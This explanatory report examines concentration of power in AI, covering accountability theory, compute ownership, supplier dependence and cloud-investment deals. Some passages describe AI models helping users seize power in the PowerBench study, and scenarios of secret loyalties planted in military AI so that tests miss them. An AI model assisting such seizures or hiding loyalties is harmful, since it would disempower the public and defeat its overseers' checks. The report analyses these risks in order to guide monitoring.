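# Monitoring concentration of power in AI across agencies and firms

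## What concentration of power in AI means and what accountability requires

Advanced artificial intelligence comes from several industries that supply one another, which analysts call the AI stack: chips, data centres and cloud services, models, and applications. Power in AI is concentrated when a few people or organisations can decide matters that affect many, and others have little ability to refuse or correct their decisions or to replace them. Competition lawyers, political scientists and researchers on catastrophic risk all study concentration of power in AI, but they do not always mean the same thing by the term.

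Companies such as Nvidia design the chips that do the arithmetic for AI, and manufacturers, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, make them. Data centres house large numbers of these chips, and cloud providers rent out the computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers, and companies of that size are called hyperscalers. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the computing power to train models, the systems that produce text, code or actions. Application companies build products on the models, such as chatbots, programming assistants and tools that sort benefit claims. Some companies do several of these jobs. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, so a developer may rent computing power from Google while competing with it.

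The chain also has more than four layers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traced it down to electricity and refined minerals and found fewer suppliers further down. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some of these chips.

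### Power, and four things people mistake for it

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Power is concentrated when few actors have this ability and the rest have no good way to refuse their demands, correct their decisions or replace them. A customer can refuse by buying elsewhere, and an employee by declining to do the work. A court or a binding shareholder vote can correct a decision, and voters can replace a government.

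Large size is compatible with all of these. Running Amazon takes about 1.5 million people, according to *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Any of them can quit, and Amazon's customers can shop elsewhere. The profile adds that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output.

Market share is harder to distinguish from power because regulators use it as a stand-in. Suppose one company runs a chatbot with 60 per cent of its market, and four rivals have 10 per cent each. Its customers pay monthly and can switch at any time to a rival product that does the same work. A second, little-known company sells a refined metal that accounts for a thousandth of the cost of an AI chip, and no other company could supply the metal within three years.

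A competition authority would notice the chatbot company. Authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The chatbot market scores 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000, and United States agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Yet the company would lose its customers if it doubled its price. The metal supplier has power because it can stop deliveries, which would leave the factory unable to make the chip at any price. Raising the metal's price would have little effect. As Akimitsu shows, a small rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so doubling the price of the metal would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost of the chip.

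So the metal supplier has concentrated power and the chatbot company, for now, mostly lacks it. Both conclusions are fragile. A prepaid contract, or software that a customer has built around one company's model, would make it harder to switch quickly and so give the chatbot company power without changing its market share. The metal supplier's power may actually belong to the state that controls its exports. In the case of gallium, that state was China, which began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

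Akimitsu's measurements also need careful interpretation. Provider shares on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, gave a concentration index of 1,149 in July 2026, roughly what nine equal firms would produce. This figure may make the market look more competitive than it is, because people who use a routing service are probably the ones who find switching easiest. When Akimitsu instead grouped frontier models by their developers' country, the index for the first part of 2026 was about 5,539. The index also counts two firms as independent even when one finances the other, which matters a good deal because cloud providers invest in AI developers.

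Wealth can help people gain power, but how much it helps varies. A post on the forum LessWrong, *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can use one kind to gain another, as when a businessman backs a politician, but the kinds are often surprisingly separate. A senior FBI official, for example, has political power but no easy way to become rich. Experts on AI risk do not always distinguish wealth from power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, defines concentrated power and unequal benefits as a single risk, but a society could share the income from AI generously and still leave every large decision to a handful of people.

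A technical lead gives power only while it lasts and only over those who cannot do without the better product. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), citing the political scientist Paul Pierson, attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, organisational routines and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch at once. A ministry that has spent ten years building procedures around a mediocre system is more locked in than one that adopted an excellent system last week.

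### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the term "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow meaning that an observer could check. In his definition, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

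Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens disagrees, because without possible consequences the actor is merely sharing information as it pleases. The consequences can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman or audit office often can only expose a failure, while parliament can punish it. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the praise people give to an organisation that behaves openly and fairly. A company can develop the virtue on its own initiative, but the mechanism requires somebody else to hold the company to account.

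Monitoring supplies the information that accountability requires, but not the justification or the consequences. Suppose a competition authority obtains the contract between a developer and its cloud provider and learns that the developer has promised to buy computing power only from that provider. If the authority cannot require the companies to explain the clause, they do not have to justify it, and if nobody can fine them, block the deal or order a change, they face no consequences. Publishing the contract would not solve this because, as Bovens notes, transparency does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine what has become visible. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to the Domesday survey of 1085, in which William I made English landowners render a count of their possessions. The king could monitor landowners thoroughly, but the survey gave nobody a way to question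 him.

Bovens wrote about officials who exercise public authority. Private companies owe no general account to the public. They owe specific accounts to separate forums, such as financial results to investors, pollution figures to an environmental agency, and evidence to a court. A company can make a decision that affects millions of people while each forum is entitled to ask about only part of it.

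### Why researchers on catastrophic risk care

Accountability mostly happens after the fact. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press book on the subject says that a forum, the body to which an actor must answer, may monitor conduct as it happens, but it places the accounting itself afterwards. This works as long as the forum still has its powers when it receives the account. Some researchers think AI could cause a forum to lose those powers before then.

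Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its potential. Their existential cases include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They class concentration of power as a systemic risk, meaning it can emerge from the way AI spreads through an economy without anyone planning it.

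Stead and Hobbs, writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, use the term "extreme" more narrowly. Three conditions must hold: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Today's concentration in the chip and cloud markets is relevant to the first condition but is weak evidence about the other two.

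### How a small group could escape the checks on it

Acquisition starts with unequal access, some of which anyone can observe now. Stead and Hobbs report that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them. It is still conjecture that a developer's AI could improve its own successors so quickly that its lead keeps growing and rivals never catch up. Developers do use AI in their research, but it is unsettled whether that will give one of them a lasting lead or speed up all of them together.

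AI affects refusal by staff more directly than any other check on power. Seizing or abusing power has always required many people, some of whom can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers may decline to fire, and officials may not act on an order. Company leaders similarly depend on boards and senior executives. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and an organiser who could do comparable work with AI systems would need to persuade far fewer people. AI is already automating some tasks, but it is only a projection that it could replace enough people to let a small group keep control of a government or a large company against everyone else's opposition.

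*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would refuse to help users shift power. It gave 576 requests in English to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. On average, the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power without anyone else losing it, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. The refusal rate for taking power rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. Telling a model that the request came from an AI agent roughly doubled the odds of refusal.

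The models resisted some requests to shift power, and resisted more as the stakes grew, but this resistance was weak. Even when the request concerned power over a whole society, they gave some help more often than not. Average refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0 per cent in the most compliant model to 35.1 per cent in the least. A person who meets a refusal can try another model, and whoever trains a model can train it to obey. The models also refused 20.3 per cent of a comparison set of sensitive requests that shifted nobody's power, so part of the effect is general caution. Martorell and colleagues tested single written requests with the models' reasoning switched off, which is very different from testing an agent with access to weapons or payrolls.

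Elections could continue but lose their influence over government. Governments depend on working people for taxes, so they have a selfish reason to keep them healthy and content. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI companies supplied most public revenue instead, that reason would disappear and politicians would cater to the companies. The LessWrong post compares the result to oil states, whose governments can fund themselves from oil and tend to have poor political records. The analogy is reasonable, but no democracy has yet gone through such a change because of AI.

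A group might also use force to bypass elections. 80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup. A government could openly train the systems to obey a leader rather than the law. A developer, or someone inside it, could build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to find. An attacker could hack the systems. All three assume that armed forces will delegate a great deal to autonomous systems with poor safeguards, and coups in mature democracies almost never happen. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that these scenarios may sound far-fetched, and considers another route, in which a group with vastly superior AI outwits everyone else, even closer to science fiction.

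Courts get less attention in this literature, though they are similarly exposed. A judge's order takes effect because officials and police carry it out. If AI systems do this work and answer to the person the order is meant to restrain, the order has no practical effect. Wholesale disregard of courts by means of AI is conjecture, but a more ordinary problem already exists. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that agencies increasingly rely on AI to make and carry out policy, while the standards for judicial review still presuppose human officials who can give reasons.

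Markets discipline a company when its customers can leave. A company can escape that discipline by becoming indispensable, which needs no new technology, or, more dramatically, by outgrowing everyone else. 80,000 Hours points out that a company or country that grew faster than the rest of the world for long enough would end up with more than 99 per cent of all resources. Starting from 1 per cent of world output, with a continuously compounded growth rate 30 percentage points a year above everyone else's, reaching 99 per cent would take about 31 years, and rivals, tax authorities and armies would all have to let it happen. The 80,000 Hours profile calls the economic routes it describes "quite speculative".

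People also have to notice what is happening before they can object. Secrecy, speed and AI advisers biased towards their makers could each make this harder, though 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied part of the problem. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised, the researcher Rose Hadshar argued that the dynamics reinforce one another, since poorer citizens resist less and confused ones fail to see the danger, which makes it easier to seize power.

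Entrenchment would make a bad period permanent. Dictators die and their supporters waver, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from human ones. Strikes would have little effect in an economy that runs without human labour, and a single world power would face no foreign rival. Entrenchment is the most conjectural step, since it requires the others to succeed and then to last. The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds "lock-in" hard to define usefully, since a society may stay in one condition because those in power keep choosing it, as well as because it has no way out.

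### Why concentration alone does not establish catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a chain of four steps. People transfer important authority to AI-mediated processes, they lose meaningful agency, realistic ways to restore it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They argue that each step needs its own argument and that evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Delegation alone proves little as long as people keep real decision rights, alternatives they can switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The same reasoning applies to a company that holds most of the world's AI chips. An argument that this concentration leads to catastrophe must still explain why regulators, rivals, employees and voters would all permanently fail to prevent it.

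Existing checks on power might hold. AI capabilities relevant to persuasion or research could level off, competition could keep good models cheap and widely available, and people who hold power now have strong reasons to defend it against newcomers. 80,000 Hours lists these possibilities among the objections to its own position. It also lists the objection that concentration could make AI safer, because a single dominant developer would feel less pressure to skimp on safety and fewer actors with dangerous capabilities could mean less misuse. Remedies carry risks as well. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so.

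These objections are good reasons to doubt any confident forecast, but monitoring is still worthwhile. Most of them depend on people keeping the ability to refuse, correct or replace, and we can check whether people still have it.

Four things would show whether it is shrinking. Dependence on particular infrastructure and companies appears in competition authorities' market studies and, where the customer is a government, in procurement agencies' contracts. Switching costs that arise from investment appear in financing and supply agreements. Listed companies partly disclose these agreements to securities regulators, and competition authorities can demand them in an investigation. Corporate structures that keep decisions away from shareholders appear in charters, prospectuses and annual filings, which securities regulators and company registries hold. Records of data centres' combined electricity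 demand in one area are spread across energy regulators, grid operators, utilities and local permitting offices.

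## Who owns the computing power and who depends on it

Any AI chip in a data centre has an owner, an operator, someone with the right to use it, and someone who can cut off that use. A company that builds a data centre for its own work fills all four roles, so people often use "owning computing power" to mean all of them. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the roles are split among different companies, and that split determines how far they depend on others.

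### One set of chips, many companies

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, traces how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. AI XPV Platform, a company created solely for this transaction, borrows money from investors to buy the racks of chips, then leases them to Anthropic for five years while retaining ownership.

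At Lake Mariner, one of five sites in the programme, project companies sponsored by the builder TeraWulf own the data centre for the chips. The cloud company Fluidstack rents it from them, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for space and operating services.

Several companies could end up controlling Anthropic's access to computing power. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom, which has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. If Fluidstack stops paying rent at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over that lease. A register of legal owners would list AI XPV Platform and TeraWulf's project companies. It would omit Broadcom and Google, whose decisions would matter most after a missed payment, because they own neither the chips nor the building.

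SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, through SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI. It rents the whole data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that the rent is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. It adds that either side can end the three-year contract on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can count on only three months of access.

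A developer's models may also run on chips that the developer does not control. Microsoft sells its own customers access to OpenAI's models and runs them on computing power that Microsoft controls. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this capacity, which OpenAI cannot move to research, may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

### Who owns the chips

Chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses the H100, a common AI chip, as a unit of computing power. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

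Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of total AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, mostly in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta individually.

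These figures rest on indirect evidence, because companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the customers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's total capital spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11 to about 13 per cent, because the lower figure would have meant Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom. It attributes all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon.

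Ownership, as Epoch AI uses the term, falls somewhere between legal ownership and operation. Epoch AI assigns chips informally, to show which companies control them. If a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, Epoch AI counts them as the provider's. If a technology company shares a data centre with outside investors, Epoch AI may count all the chips there as the company's. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out again, which makes that capacity harder to assign. The count leaves out chips smuggled into China and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are few in number. It includes chips once the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

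An Epoch AI newsletter about the same dataset gave a lower share for the five companies, about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent. The two versions differ by about four percentage points for the end of 2025, roughly half the rise they describe, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

The figures also go out of date quickly. The amount of new capacity the industry adds doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In July 2026 the 60 or so largest AI data centres had capacity equivalent to about 12 million H100s, including some still under construction. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, put this at roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed total, which implies a total of about 44 million, more than double the number sold by the end of 2025. The five companies' share of the newer chips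 could be higher or lower. One sign that it is lower is that Nvidia said, in the quarter ending in January 2026, that its other customers were driving its growth.

### Who uses them

The developers of the most advanced models use much less computing power than the five large owners hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much five of these developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

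| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main source of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent, plus some rented capacity |
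| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's total depends on how quickly companies put new chips to work. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share would then be 38 per cent or 51 per cent. Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative and concluded that the five probably used less than half. Smaller developers, openly available models, scientific research and systems that select advertisements and social media posts presumably account for much of the rest.

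The estimates for individual developers vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into chip numbers using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave nearly the same answer, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate to allow for bias.

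OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. SpaceXAI owned most of its computing power even before SpaceX acquired it, and has since begun renting some to others. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory rely mainly on their parent companies' chips but don't necessarily control them. DeepMind used between a third and two-fifths of Google's total computing power, depending on how many of Google's chips were running. Google's managers decide how to divide the rest among search, advertising and outside customers, including Anthropic. This gives Google influence over its competitors that DeepMind's share doesn't measure.

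The renters are growing quickly. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a simple illustration of where this could lead. If the two largest renters hold 20 per cent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total every year, they double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80 per cent within five. The newsletter calls this naive, with good reason, since chip factories would have to keep up. Still, it suggests that the surplus computing power developers could turn to in an emergency may shrink.

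### What the concentration index gives

For n owners with percentage shares s₁ to sₙ, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If the five largest owners held equal shares of their combined 71 per cent, each would have 14.2 per cent and contribute 201.6 points (14.2²). Together they would contribute about 1,008 points, well below the 1,800 in the 2023 American merger guidelines.

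For a combined share of 71 per cent, the figure is lowest when the companies' shares are equal, but their actual shares are unequal. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported Epoch AI's estimates of each company's holdings. Dividing these by 20 million gives the shares below.

| Owner | Holdings (million H100-equivalents) | Share (per cent) | Share squared |
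|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25 | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Five together | 14.25 | 71.25 | 1,239 |

Epoch AI believes that every owner in the remaining 29 per cent is smaller than the hyperscalers. If none of them holds more than Oracle's 5 per cent, together they add at most about 140 points to the index, for a total of around 1,380. Concentration in the ownership of AI computing power was therefore well below the American threshold at the end of 2025, even on assumptions that push the index up.

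The number depends on how the market is defined. Developers cannot rent capacity from Meta, which has no cloud business. Without Meta's chips, the other four companies contribute about 1,410 points. Most of their capacity is also already taken. For a developer whose supplier has just given notice, the relevant market is capacity that is free now or soon, and no public data show who holds it.

Measured concentration changes most one layer down the AI stack, rising from moderate to very high when the same chips are sorted by designer instead of owner. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65 per cent, and Google's TPUs made up nearly 20 per cent. The squares of these two shares alone add up to 4,225 + 400 = 4,625.

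TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips for the companies that design them, including companies that compete with one another. If its share were 90 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for manufacturing would be at least 8,100.

### Suppliers in common

The index counts each owner as a separate source of supply. This is reasonable when a merger authority is asking whether two companies compete, but misleading when the question is what would happen if one company failed or refused to deal.

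Leading AI developers often have contracts with the same cloud companies. By May 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had signed agreements for computing power from Google, on which DeepMind also relies. Google supplies, or has agreed to supply, four of the five developers in the table of users. CoreWeave, a much smaller cloud company, had agreements with three of them. A change in Google's terms or a serious fault in its data centres could affect most of the leading developers at the same time, whatever their shares of the chatbot market.

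The cloud providers in turn share a chip designer, Nvidia. Microsoft and Oracle both rely mostly on its chips, so a developer that moves from one to the other still depends on Nvidia. Google is the main exception, with about three-quarters of its computing power in its own chips, called TPUs. Google has also bought large quantities of Nvidia chips, which an industry analyst cited by Epoch AI attributes to a shortage of TPUs.

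In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) points out that customers may see several competing models that all need the same cloud, chips or distribution platform. Looking for concentration among models alone would miss this shared dependence. Marciniak argues that analysts should study the whole network of contracts and technical links instead of any single market. His argument is conceptual, but the overlap between the developers' contracts supports it.

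### Measuring dependence

Dependence is how much one party needs what another supplies, given the alternatives it could switch to soon enough. Timing matters because almost anything can be replaced eventually. Herrera (2026) similarly argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that a system becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it and cannot replace it without significant disruption.

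Three measurements would make this definition usable. The simplest is the share of a developer's computing power that comes from its largest supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium chips at two large campuses provided Anthropic with the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That is 42 to 59 per cent of the median estimate of Anthropic's total computing power. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips from Amazon, so Amazon's full share was higher.

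The number of months needed to replace a supplier is harder to establish. Installation can be quick. In May 2025, CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and earning revenue, and later "within weeks". Getting the chips and a building with enough power takes much longer. Even with contracts signed, deliveries of the gigawatt of TPUs that Anthropic leased will take more than a year. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* makes a related distinction between capacity under contract and capacity that has power, permits and a connection. Contracted replacement capacity should not count until it can run a model.

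A supplier's rights to suspend or end service determine how much warning a developer gets. An observer would need to know the notice period, the permitted grounds, who decides whether those grounds exist, and whether the supplier must keep the service running while the developer moves to another supplier. Governments can also interrupt service, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States.

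These measurements can be combined to estimate how much computing power a developer would lose if a supplier cut it off. Let s be the supplier's share of the developer's computing power, r the months needed to replace it and n the months of notice. If r is greater than n, and all of the replacement arrives at the end, the developer loses s × (r − n) months of its total computing power. With a share of 40 per cent, a replacement time of 12 months and a notice period of 3 months, the loss is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 months. If the replacement arrives at a steady pace from the day of the notice, the loss is only about 1.35 months. The formula ignores prices and treats all computing power as equally valuable, although losing the chips that serve customers would disrupt the developer sooner than losing those used for experiments.

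Most of the inputs needed to calculate these shares are not public. The 90-day clause for Colossus 1 was disclosed because SpaceX was preparing to sell stock. Even a list of suppliers is hard to assemble. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the filings of companies that supply it, invest in it or host its equipment, and counted 18 ties between them. In only four cases did both companies name each other. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, but its prospectus did not mention the company. The tie appears only in Akamai's filings, so anyone working from the prospectus alone would have calculated the wrong shares.

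### A developer with three suppliers

A hypothetical developer rents 40 per cent of its computing power from one cloud, 35 per cent from a second and 25 per cent from a third. All three clouds use chips from the same designer, and one manufacturer makes them. The developer looks fairly safe by the simplest measure, because no cloud provides half of its computing power.

If the largest cloud gives three months' notice, the shared chip design now helps, because the developer's software already runs on the other two clouds' equipment. If those clouds have idle capacity, the developer might move within weeks, before the notice expires, and lose nothing. If they are full, it may have to wait a year for new construction, and the loss could approach the 3.6 months calculated above. A developer's dependence under the same contract can therefore vary greatly with how much spare capacity the market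 has.

Now suppose that the chip designer, whose share at this layer is 100 per cent, stops selling to all three clouds. The chips already in place keep working, so the developer can still serve its customers the next day, but it will struggle to grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and a developer that had planned to do the same would have a quarter of the intended amount after a year. It could look for another designer's chips, but it would have to adapt its software and compete for a limited supply. If the manufacturer stopped production instead, switching designers would probably not help, since most designers use the same factories.

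Monitors need to calculate the largest supplier's share separately for cloud providers, chip designers and chip manufacturers. Adding a fourth cloud provider that uses the same chips would reduce the largest cloud provider's share but leave the largest chip designer's and manufacturer's shares unchanged.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI relied principally on three clouds, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and mostly on Nvidia chips. Anthropic relied heavily on one cloud, Amazon, but divided its work among Nvidia, Trainium and TPU chips, so it was less exposed to any one chip designer. Both companies needed TSMC to manufacture their chips. OpenAI would therefore have looked less dependent than Anthropic in a count of clouds alone, but more dependent in a count of chip designers alone. Anthropic has since added clouds, and Forkast reports that it also plans to use 2 gigawatts of AMD chips.

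### The case for renting

Renting expensive equipment is normal and often efficient. Cloud providers can spread the cost of buildings and specialist staff over many customers, and they can offer the space to another customer when one leaves. A young company can also use far more equipment than it could afford to buy. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion construction programme in November 2025.

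Renting can also ease a forecasting problem for developers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that they often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Buying too much hurts their margins, and if they buy too little, customers run into usage limits and may leave. A cloud with hundreds of tenants can absorb such mistakes more easily than a single developer can, provided the tenants do not all need more capacity at the same time.

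This is a good argument against treating every rental as a sign of lost independence. It is weaker for long contracts that require a developer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused, because the developer then carries much of the risk that renting was supposed to remove. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. A rental can also be efficient while it lasts and still leave the developer dependent on a provider that may change its mind.

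An AI developer that owns its data centres no longer needs a cloud provider's consent to keep running, but it still has to buy its next generation of chips from the same few designers. SpaceXAI is already in this position. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, and *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes the leading laboratories as turning into hyperscalers themselves.

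Providers also depend on their customers. Epoch AI calculates that if Amazon's own Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 58 per cent of all the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had deployed. In that case, cutting Anthropic off would have been expensive for Amazon. How much this protects Anthropic depends on the market. Prices for an hour of chip time rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and in such conditions Amazon could probably find new customers faster than Anthropic could find new chips. If demand fell, Amazon would be left with chips that few other customers had written software for, and Anthropic would be in the stronger bargaining position.

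## How investment makes it costly to change supplier

A developer may be unable to afford a move to a cheaper cloud provider because of switching costs, which are everything it would lose by changing supplier, apart from any difference in price. Cloud contracts can raise these costs by setting a minimum commitment, a sum the customer must pay whether or not it uses the service. In AI, the supplier that receives these payments often also owns part of the customer.

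The most detailed public account of such deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by technology staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce US competition law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the staff published their findings in January 2025.

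Staff read internal company documents that outsiders never see, but they gathered no evidence from other companies in the market. To protect trade secrets, they often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a clause, without naming the partnership. Readers can therefore learn what kinds of terms these contracts contain but cannot reconstruct any single contract.

### What the investors received

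According to press reports and company statements that staff compiled, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the cloud providers received large stakes or rights to profits, and in several cases a share of the developer's revenue. The profit that OpenAI could allocate to Microsoft was capped at $92 billion, according to press reports. Some companies' internal documents discussed the possibility of the cloud provider buying the developer outright, while others were less enthusiastic about the idea.

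Amazon and Google held non-voting shares, but an investor can influence a company without votes. At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Staff cautioned that the partners had used their rights to very different degrees.

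Some clauses restricted the developer's dealings with other companies. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019. Other contracts required parity, meaning the cloud provider had to receive terms or products as good as anyone else's. At least one of them barred the developer from releasing a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, and from attracting customers by keeping a substantially better model for its own service.

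### Circular spending

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for when an investor's money returns to it as payment for its own products. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. The Google commitment was more than Google had invested in Anthropic at the time.

Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $4 billion on the provider's services over five years. If those services cost the provider $2.8 billion to supply, it acquires a $4 billion stake for a net outlay of $2.8 billion. It also reports $4 billion in sales, funded by its own investment rather than by outside customers. The developer still receives computing power, just as people who borrow from a car maker to buy its cars receive cars, and such sales are generally considered real. But an investor who judges demand for AI from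 the provider's sales would be partly measuring the provider's own investment.

At least one of the companies claimed publicly that its investments and cloud contracts were separate and that different teams had negotiated them, but the internal documents suggested that several companies saw a link. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. One also considered the risk small because, if the developer ran out of money, the provider could sell the equipment's capacity to others or use it internally. This reasoning is sound for the failure of a single developer, but it would be much less reassuring if demand for AI fell everywhere at once.

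### Contractual and technical switching costs

The staff report divides the costs of leaving a supplier into contractual and technical ones. Contractual costs include spending commitments, exclusivity clauses and the loss of future funding if an investor will provide more money only to a developer that stays on its cloud. Staff also suspected that developers accept longer commitments when investment, discounted computing power and cloud contracts are offered as one package. These developers' largest funders were also their suppliers, so the developers had limited room to negotiate each part separately.

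A contract can make it very costly to change supplier. For example, a developer might owe supplier A $6 billion over three years whether or not it uses the service. Rival B would do the same work for $4.5 billion, and moving would cost $0.3 billion.
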